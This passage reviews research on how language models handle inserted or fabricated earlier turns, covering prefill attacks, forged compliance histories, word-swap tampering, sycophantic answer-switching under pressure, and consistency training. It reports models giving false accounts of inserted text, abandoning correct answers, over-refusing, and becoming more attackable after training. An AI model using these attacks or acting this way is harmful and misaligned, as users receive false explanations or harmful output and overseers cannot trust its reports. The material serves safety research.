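Removing the refusal direction almost eliminated the gap in all five models. But removing a random direction also narrowed it in four of them, and by about as much in Qwen3 14B. Recognition therefore depends partly on the refusal mechanism. The evidence for a specific link is clearest in Gemma 3 27B, where removing random directions did not narrow the gap.

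The Qwen models claimed harmless inserted text as often as their own, which supports the researchers' suspicion that these models were reacting to harmful content rather than detecting insertion. The Gemma models disowned harmless prefills even more often than harmful ones. That cannot be a reaction to harm, though it may be a reaction to the reply beginning off topic.

The results also depended on the question. When the user asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, Qwen models denied it almost every time, with or without a prefill. Llama 3.1 8B denied it for 97.5% of replies without a prefill and 83.4% of replies with one.

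### Training models to disown prefilled replies

Nguyen and colleagues then trained nine of the models to answer the question about intention correctly, by saying they had intended replies written without a prefill and had not intended those that began with a harmful one. They tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO, and tested the models on 584 requests from a benchmark not used in training.

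All three methods widened the recognition gap in every model with at least 8 billion parameters. Much of the improvement came from models claiming more of their genuine replies. Llama 3.1 8B claimed 39.9% of its genuine replies as its own before training and between 71% and 80% afterwards, while its claim rate for harmful prefilled replies fell from 19.2% to between 4% and 16%.

This improvement did not transfer to the question about tampering, where Llama 3.1 8B's gap shrank from 12.7 points to between 0 and 5.3, and Gemma 3 12B's shrank from 21.2 to between 13.2 and 16.4. Before training, Gemma 3 27B denied tampering more often after a prefill than without one, and training made this worse. The six other models had almost no gap before training and mostly still had none afterwards. The training had evidently taught the models to answer one question without teaching them to tell who had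 written the text.

Training also made most of the models easier to attack. The success rate of harmful prefills rose from 39.6% to between 66% and 68% on Gemma 3 27B, and from 47.6% to about 61% on Qwen3 8B. It fell slightly on Llama 3.1 8B, but rose there too when a larger judge model scored the same replies. By that judge's scores, the success rate rose in 26 of the 27 combinations of model and method, by about 23 points on Gemma 3 27B and by at most 6.5 points on the other models.

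The researchers think this happened because a model uses the same weights to answer the follow-up question and to continue a harmful reply, so training it on one task can disturb the other. The contrast with recovery training supports this explanation, since recovery training has a model practise refusing partway through a harmful reply, while this model practised disowning the reply only after finishing it.

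But what the model was trained on may matter less than the fact that it was trained further, since harmless fine-tuning also weakened the recovery-trained model that Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested. Nguyen and colleagues did not train a comparison model on unrelated text, so their results cannot separate the effect of learning to recognise prefills from that of further training in general.

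### Comparing a reply with what the model would have written

A model could detect an insertion by comparing the text with what it would have written itself. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports evidence of such a comparison in Llama 3.1 70B. The study used eight pairs of prompts, each with an open prompt and a specific one. In one pair, the open prompt asks the model to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and the specific prompt asks it to describe haggis. When the researchers repeated an open prompt, the model chose the same topic much more often than the version without post-training did. The post-trained model therefore seems to settle on a topic before it starts to write.

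The researchers then gave the model an open prompt, started its answer with text on the specific topic, and told it to report afterwards whether the beginning was a prefill. In five of the eight pairs, it reported a prefill with a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

As a model reads a conversation, it stores information about each token and uses that information when writing later ones. G. and Lindsey replaced the information stored for the open prompt with that stored for the specific one, so that the model's intended topic matched the prefill. The probability that the model reported a prefill fell below 0.01 in four of the five pairs and to 0.16 in the other.

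In the reverse experiment, the model chose its own topic freely, and the researchers changed the stored intent so that it no longer matched the answer. They could make the model falsely report a prefill in all eight pairs, though in some pairs this depended on when they made the change. The change worked even after the model had finished its answer, which suggests that the model compares its stored intent with the answer only when it has to give a verdict.

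Models also react to their own text without being asked about it. G. and Lindsey compared five models with 27 to 72 billion parameters and found that each was more certain of the next token when reading its own replies than when reading the others' replies. The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters. Part of the effect seems to come from an internal representation of how surprising the latest token was. The verdict on prefills, however, did not depend on this representation. It stayed the same when the researchers transferred only the part of the stored information that lay along the surprise and entropy representations.

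This mechanism cannot establish who wrote a turn. The stored intent comes from the user's message and reflects what the model would write, not a memory of what it wrote. A fabricated turn that agreed with the intent would therefore pass the test, and a genuine turn on an unusual topic might fail it. The evidence on verdicts comes from a single model and a few short prompts, and all the insertions were in the reply in progress.

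### Words swapped while the model is writing

Models rarely report tampering unprompted, even when it is blatant. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, asked 19 open models simple questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. Whenever a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word such as "canoe", and the model continued from the altered text. Each model received 10,100 combinations of question and replacement word. Three other language models judged the replies by majority vote.

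Depending on the model, between 62% and 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word, though 12% to 48% still contained the right answer. The models remarked that a word was out of place in 1% to 46% of replies. They stated that one word had replaced another in fewer than 0.1% of replies overall, and no model did so in more than 1.3%.

When models commented on the odd word, they usually gave a false explanation. After the program inserted "scarf" into a reply by Gemma 3 27B, the model claimed to have been playful. Qwen2.5 14B blamed a typing mistake by the user.

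Cetoli also measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a token. Surprisal rose after the swaps in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). But the size of the rise poorly predicted how often a model remarked on the odd word. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise and remarked on the word in 13% of its replies. Qwen2.5 14B, whose rise was a third as large, did so in 46%.

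Cetoli concludes that every model registers the swap internally. The swap does change each model's predictions, but a strange word makes the following text harder to predict whoever wrote it. The test also made it unusually difficult for models to explain what had gone wrong, because the program kept replacing "the" in their explanations. The near-zero rate therefore measures how seldom models report tampering under these conditions, not how often they could detect it if asked.

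### Whether resistance needs detection

A model can resist inserted text without detecting it, especially when it has a firm view on the subject. Wang and colleagues repeated their test with 331 questions about everyday ethics and about matters such as power-seeking and deception. Opus 4.5 resisted inserted reasoning 86.8% of the time, compared with 48.7% on questions about harmless preferences. Its balanced accuracy at detecting the insertions fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, barely better than guessing.

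Opus almost never disowned the inserted text in these cases. Sometimes it objected that the question was leading, and sometimes it accepted the text as its own mistake. In one case, the fabricated verdict was that waking a niece for school is immoral. Opus reversed it and called its first response absurd overthinking.

Better recognition does not guarantee resistance either. The models that Nguyen and colleagues trained answered the question about intention more accurately after training but were more likely to continue a harmful prefill. The two results come from different models and tests, but both suggest that developers should train and measure resistance directly instead of expecting better recognition to produce it.

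A model may not need to detect inserted turns to handle harmful requests. If it gives its earlier agreements no authority, as OpenAI asks in its Model Spec, an attacker gains nothing by forging one in the model's style. This still needs a direct test, because Wang and colleagues' 331 questions did not include harmful requests that the assistant appeared to have accepted.

Detection would matter more for plausible content that the model has no firm view on, such as an invented measurement or a decision the user supposedly approved. Such a turn need not conflict with anything the model would write, and a careful forger can match the model's style. A model that rejected these turns without proof of forgery would also reject many genuine ones. Conversation histories that are signed or stored on the server would be more reliable here than the model's judgement.

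## What it costs to distrust earlier turns

The harm from distrusting earlier turns depends on how much the model needs them and how often it abandons something correct.

### Conversations without the assistant's replies

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models' earlier replies help them by removing those replies from real conversations. Three small open models and GPT-5.2 answered every user message after the first in 350 conversations of five to ten exchanges, taken from two public collections. They answered each message once with the full history and once with each of four shortened versions. GPT-5 compared each pair of replies for quality and for staying on topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 74 of them on quality.

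| What the model saw besides the current message | Models that did about as well on quality | Models that did about as well on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Latest exchange only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User's messages only | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

A shortened history counted as doing "about as well" even if the confidence intervals of the two win rates were up to 10 percentage points apart, so it could lose clearly more comparisons than it won and still pass. But most of the shortened versions used only about an eighth of the text, and the abstract of *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* on the ICLR website reports a reduction of up to ten times.

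Models could manage with less of the conversation history partly because users often change the subject. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the later user messages as self-contained, such as a request to outline an unmade Wes Anderson film after a request about Christopher Nolan. Another 30.5% gave specific feedback on an earlier turn, and 33.1% referred to an earlier turn without giving specific feedback.

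Removing the assistant's earlier replies made little difference on self-contained messages but hurt on follow-ups, where responses written without those replies won only about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2. In one conversation, the user had asked for references and then wrote that the second one was not working. The model needed to see its faulty reply to correct it, because otherwise it couldn't know which reference the user meant.

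In the main test the assistant replies came from the public collections, so the tested models were mostly reading another model's text. Huang and colleagues also let each model build up its own replies. Two of the small models did better without their earlier replies, although one of these results reversed slightly when GPT-5 judged only the final answers. GPT-5.2, the strongest of the four, still gave better answers when it could see its earlier replies.

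### Old replies that spoil new ones

Earlier replies can also make later ones worse. The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to look for what they call context pollution, in which something from an earlier reply wrongly carries over into a later one. It found this in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%), across 59 of 150 conversations. Most often, GPT-5.2 kept to the content or style of an earlier reply after the user had asked for something else. One user asked for code that used t-SNE instead of UMAP (two methods of plotting complex data), and the model kept a setting from the UMAP code that caused a bug.

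To check whether the length of the history caused the errors, the researchers replaced the assistant's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. None of the 96 cases in the three main categories recurred. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can't carry over a false fact that is no longer in the transcript. Some of the errors might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history.

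In one of these tests, GPT-5.2 rejected the inserted text but took the blame for it, apologising to the user and saying that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies". Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes did the same when Wang and colleagues gave it fabricated preferences.

Ideally, a system would drop the old replies only when they don't help. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict this from the user's message and the conversation so far, and combined its prediction with a charge for length:

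score = P(full history gives the better reply) − *λ* × (length of the assistant's history / average length).

The system keeps the history if the score reaches a chosen threshold, and *λ* sets how much length matters. With settings that preserved over 99% of the performance of the full history, the system still used 87% of the tokens. In another test, it saved 37.7% of the tokens for GPT-5.2, but its replies were worse on 8.4% of turns. The classifier's predictions were only moderately accurate, which suggests that it is hard to tell in advance which earlier replies a model will need.

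### When seeing an earlier answer prevents repetition

On some questions a model should avoid repeating itself, which requires seeing its earlier answers. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for a random digit in many separate sessions, and it chose 7 about 70% of the time. When they repeated the request within one conversation, each digit came up about 10% of the time.

The researchers did this for 36 questions on eight models, comparing 30 separate sessions with 30 turns of one conversation. The B-score of an answer *a* is the difference in how often it appears:

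B-score(*a*) = P(*a* in separate sessions) − P(*a* in one conversation).

A positive score means that the model gives the answer less often once it can see its earlier answers. The formula for deference would give a negative value in that case.

| Type of question | GPT-4o's most common answer, separate sessions | The same answer, one conversation | Average B-score, eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
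| Random choice | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Opinion | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Hard, with one right answer | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Easy, with one right answer | almost always right | almost unchanged | 0.06 |

The first row is close to the 0.25 expected from a fair choice among four options, which most of those questions offered. Vo and colleagues describe this as the model correcting its own bias. A model that rotated through the options would also produce an even spread, so the result does not prove that the model chose at random. But a model that ignored its earlier answers could not rotate, and would presumably go back to 7.

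On hard questions, drifting away from a favourite answer helps only if that answer was wrong, and the average B-score for these questions covers only such cases. If the favourite was right, the same tendency would lead the model to abandon it.

### Giving up a right answer

Models can also abandon a good answer because somebody objects. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that a model sticks to an answer only when it believes the answer is its own, and also measured how easily criticism makes a model switch. Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt then either showed its choice or replaced it with "xx", and added advice from another model whose stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree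 or give no answer.

Across all types of advice, Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%.

A rational reasoner would sometimes switch as well. Suppose the model gives its first choice a probability *c* of being right, and the adviser is right with probability *q*. After the adviser disagrees, Bayes' rule gives the first choice a probability of

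(1 − *q*)*c* / ((1 − *q*)*c* + *q*(1 − *c*)).

When an adviser disagrees, the probability that the model's first answer is right falls below one half exactly when the model's confidence *c* is smaller than the adviser's accuracy *q*, so the model should switch only in that case. A model that is 90% sure should still be about 86% sure after a 60% accurate adviser disagrees. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma switched far too readily when it could not see its first answer.

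| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence below which switching is rational | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

On a question with two options, an adviser that is right 50% of the time is no better than chance, yet its disagreement was enough to overturn answers in which Gemma had 70% confidence. On average, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have after disagreement and 1.1 times as far after agreement.

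Seeing the first answer had the opposite effect. The next table shows Gemma's final confidence in its first choice minus an ideal reasoner's, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| Agrees | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Disagrees | −0.300 | 0.086 |

When Gemma received no advice, seeing its own answer made it much too confident. When the adviser disagreed, this overconfidence offset Gemma's overreaction to the disagreement, and its final confidence was fairly close to ideal. Training a model to be less attached to its earlier answers, without also reducing the overreaction, could therefore make it give way to almost any objection. The experiment can't settle this, because hiding an answer is different from training a model to trust it less.

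GPT-4o showed both biases. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to answers it could see, though Kumaran and colleagues could not measure its confidence. They published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, but they tested models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may weigh advice better.

In a further experiment, the researchers asked which of two numbers was even, a question the model always got right, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Averaged over all kinds of advice, the model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its genuine answer 8.8% of the time. It was evidently rereading the question and not just copying the earlier turn, although it kept about a quarter of the obviously wrong answers.

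### Eight rounds of objections

A user who keeps objecting is a harder test than a single piece of advice. *Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025) introduces MT-Consistency, a benchmark built from multiple-choice questions on 44 subjects. After the model answers, the user challenges it for up to eight rounds. Sometimes the user just asks whether the model is sure, and sometimes the user is rude, claims expert knowledge or pushes a wrong option, but never offers any evidence. The study focuses on questions that the model answers correctly at first, so the model should always keep its answer.

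The researchers wanted a measure that treats an early lapse as worse than a late one. They write *s*ᵢ = 1 if the answer is correct in round *i* and 0 if it isn't, and define position-weighted consistency as

*s*₀ + *s*₁*γ* + *s*₂*γ*² + … ,

where *γ* is a fixed number between 0 and ½. Keeping *γ* below ½ ensures that a correct answer in one round counts for more than correct answers in all the later rounds together.

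With *γ* = 0.45 and eight rounds, a model that holds out in the first round and is wrong in the other seven scores 1 on this measure, while one that slips in the first round and is right in the next seven scores only 0.82. The researchers say that the measure rewards quick recovery. It does among models that slipped in the same round, but a model that slips earlier always scores below one that slips later. The measure would therefore be a poor guide to whether training has taught a model to recover.

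| Model | Average accuracy under challenge | Average round of the first change | Position-weighted consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 6.84 | 1.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.1% | 4.38 | 1.51 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 60.9% | 6.02 | 1.64 |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 5.28 | 1.53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.8% | 3.88 | 1.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.6% | 4.59 | 1.45 |

Models that knew the answer did not always keep to it when challenged. Claude was right 85% of the time before any challenge and GPT-4o 78%, but GPT-4o did better afterwards. These figures don't give an exact rate of abandoned answers, because the formula for accuracy under challenge counts every question, while the researchers describe the study as following only those answered correctly at first. The paper's text also gives earlier first changes of answer for Gemini (2.65) and Llama (3.86) than its table does, though Gemini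 changes soonest in both.

Repeating the same objection had little effect. Eight different objections in random order did more harm, especially to Claude and Qwen. GPT-4o's accuracy was 71% by default and when the researchers told it to expect a hostile user, but fell to 64% when they told it to expect a friendly one.

As a remedy, they attached a confidence score, calculated from the model's token probabilities, to each earlier answer in the transcript. GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 71.3% to 74.8% and hardly declined over the eight rounds. This method keeps the history but labels how far to trust each answer, which is more selective than general distrust. The benchmark can't show whether the scores also help a model give up a wrong answer, since a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score.

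The scores might even make that harder. Kumaran and colleagues found that a visible answer raised Gemma's confidence by 0.21 without any new evidence, so a score calculated later in a conversation may partly measure the model's commitment to its earlier answers. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, reaches a similar conclusion about the confidence that models state in words, using a test in which they may decline to answer.

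### Repairs and spoiled answers

Whether a habit of revising earlier turns pays depends on three rates. Let *e* be the share of earlier turns that are wrong, *r* the share of those that the model puts right, and *f* the share of correct turns that it wrongly revises. Among *N* turns,

repaired = *N* × *e* × *r*, and spoiled = *N* × (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Suppose that 5% of 10,000 earlier turns are wrong, and that a model revises 80% of the wrong turns and 5% of the right ones. It corrects 400 turns and spoils 475. The model is 16 times as likely to revise a wrong turn as a right one, yet it ends up with 75 more wrong turns because right turns were 19 times as common.

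The next table gives the net gain per 10,000 turns when the model still repairs 80% of the wrong ones. All the rates are invented for illustration.

| Share of earlier turns that are wrong | 1% of right turns revised | 5% of right turns revised | 10% of right turns revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −19 | −415 | −910 |
| 5% | +305 | −75 | −550 |
| 10% | +710 | +350 | −100 |
| 20% | +1,520 | +1,200 | +800 |

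Setting repairs equal to spoiled turns gives the error rate at which revising starts to pay:

*e* = *f* / (*r* + *f*).

With the rates in the example, that is 5.9%. As models improve and *e* falls, the same willingness to revise starts to do more harm than good, unless *f* falls too.

In the experiment with even numbers, Gemma changed 74.5% of wrong answers and 8.8% of right ones, so its behaviour would do more good than harm only if more than about 11% of its earlier answers were wrong. Wang and colleagues' warning about tampering raised Opus 4.5's resistance to inserted text by 17 to 45 percentage points, but also made the model go back on its own past turns 11 points more often. If a reversed preference counts as a spoiled turn, the warning does more good than harm only when the share of inserted turns exceeds a threshold between 20% and 39%, which few ordinary conversations come near.

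The same calculation applies to Tsui's finding that the word "Wait" raised recovery from inserted errors in school maths from 18.3% to 79.6%. If 5% of solutions contained an error, the word would do more harm than good once it led the model to abandon more than about 3.2% of the correct solutions. Tsui did not measure how often the model abandoned correct solutions.

These sums treat all mistakes as equally bad. If leaving a bad turn in place is *w* times as costly as spoiling a good one, revising pays when

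*w* × *e* × *r* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

If one turn in 10,000 belongs to a fabricated compliance history, *r* is 80% and *f* is 5%, distrust is worthwhile only if following the forgery is at least about 625 times as bad as spoiling an ordinary turn. If *f* is 0.1%, the ratio falls to 12.5. Developers may well decide that following a forgery is 625 times as bad for the most dangerous requests, but not for rude language. Some recovery training caused over-refusal, which is a similar trade-off because the model withholds harmless answers to avoid a rare harmful one.

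### Revising on evidence

General distrust makes a model more willing to revise every turn, so *r* and *f* tend to rise together. If the model instead reconsiders a turn only when something suggests it is wrong, it leaves most correct turns alone. The trigger might be code that fails a test, a sum that comes out differently when the model redoes it, or a document that contradicts the earlier claim.

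If such a sign appears for 80% of the 500 wrong turns and 2% of the 9,500 right ones, the model reconsiders 590 of the same 10,000 turns, of which 400 (68%) are wrong. If it revises 80% of these wrong turns and 5% of the right ones, as before, it repairs 320 and spoils about 10. It corrects fewer errors than the distrustful model, but it ends up with 310 more right turns instead of 75 fewer. Even if it spoiled half of the right turns it reconsidered, it would lose 95, for a net gain of 225.

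How much a model gains from doubting an earlier answer depends on how reliable the sign of error is. A user's bare disagreement is weak evidence, since people object to right answers as well as wrong ones, and the challenges in MT-Consistency carry no information. Gemma's behaviour with the coin-tossing adviser shows that a model can treat even an uninformative objection as evidence. Training on conversations where the user is always right to object would probably make this worse, just as RECAP made models less helpful when only the harmful requests came with flawed openings.

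B-score is one way to get a sign that an answer may be wrong without outside information. When Vo and colleagues used it to help decide whether to accept or reject a model's answers, the accuracy of those decisions rose by 9.3 points on their own questions and 2.9 on standard benchmarks. At their settings, it takes 60 replies per question, which is a lot for a chat.

When a fabricated history shows a model complying with harmful requests, the model can recognize the problem from the harmful request itself. It can refuse that request without doubting an earlier turn about train times or a file name.

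### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers could train models that give way too easily to be more consistent, but this also has risks. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods at the UK's AI Security Institute that reward a model for agreeing with itself across repeated attempts or differently worded prompts, not across the turns of a conversation. The researchers applied them to open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that they had deliberately trained to misbehave in one of four ways.

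The table shows how often the misbehaviour decreased across all the methods, and how much it changed under two of them. One of these two trains the model to answer a leading version of a question the same way it answers a neutral version. The other makes the model's internal states match across the two versions.

| Misbehaviour | Runs in which it became rarer | Matching answers (percentage points) | Matching internal states (percentage points) |
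|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how its work is scored | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow harmful topic | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Relying on irrelevant cues | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes behaviour that varies between attempts and strengthens behaviour that stays the same. A model that exploits its scoring does so in many different ways, whereas a sycophantic one nearly always agrees and praises in the same way. If a model already flatters the user when answering the neutral question, training it to answer the leading question the same way copies the flattery into that answer too.

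In a control experiment, training the models on single answers of their own, without selecting for consistency, also reduced the first two kinds of misbehaviour in most runs but left sycophancy almost unchanged. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training on the model's own text, while choosing or refining the answers may cause the increase in sycophancy. The increase occurred mainly in base models, which have not been through post-training. On average, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 and fell by 0.2 in the versions trained to follow instructions. Earlier researchers had used the two methods in the table to reduce sycophancy, but they started from ordinary models that were seldom sycophantic on neutral questions.

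Compliance with harmful requests also increased in 489 of 494 runs, from an average score of 0.003 to 0.113 on a standard test. Further training can weaken refusals in general, which may explain some of this increase.

Africa and Mani did not train any model to agree with its earlier turns, so their results apply to conversations only by analogy. Rewarding a model for such agreement would have a similar weakness, because the reward would depend on whether the new reply matched the old one, not on whether the old one was right. A model trained that way would learn to stand by a correct date under pressure, but it might also learn to stand by a forged agreement.
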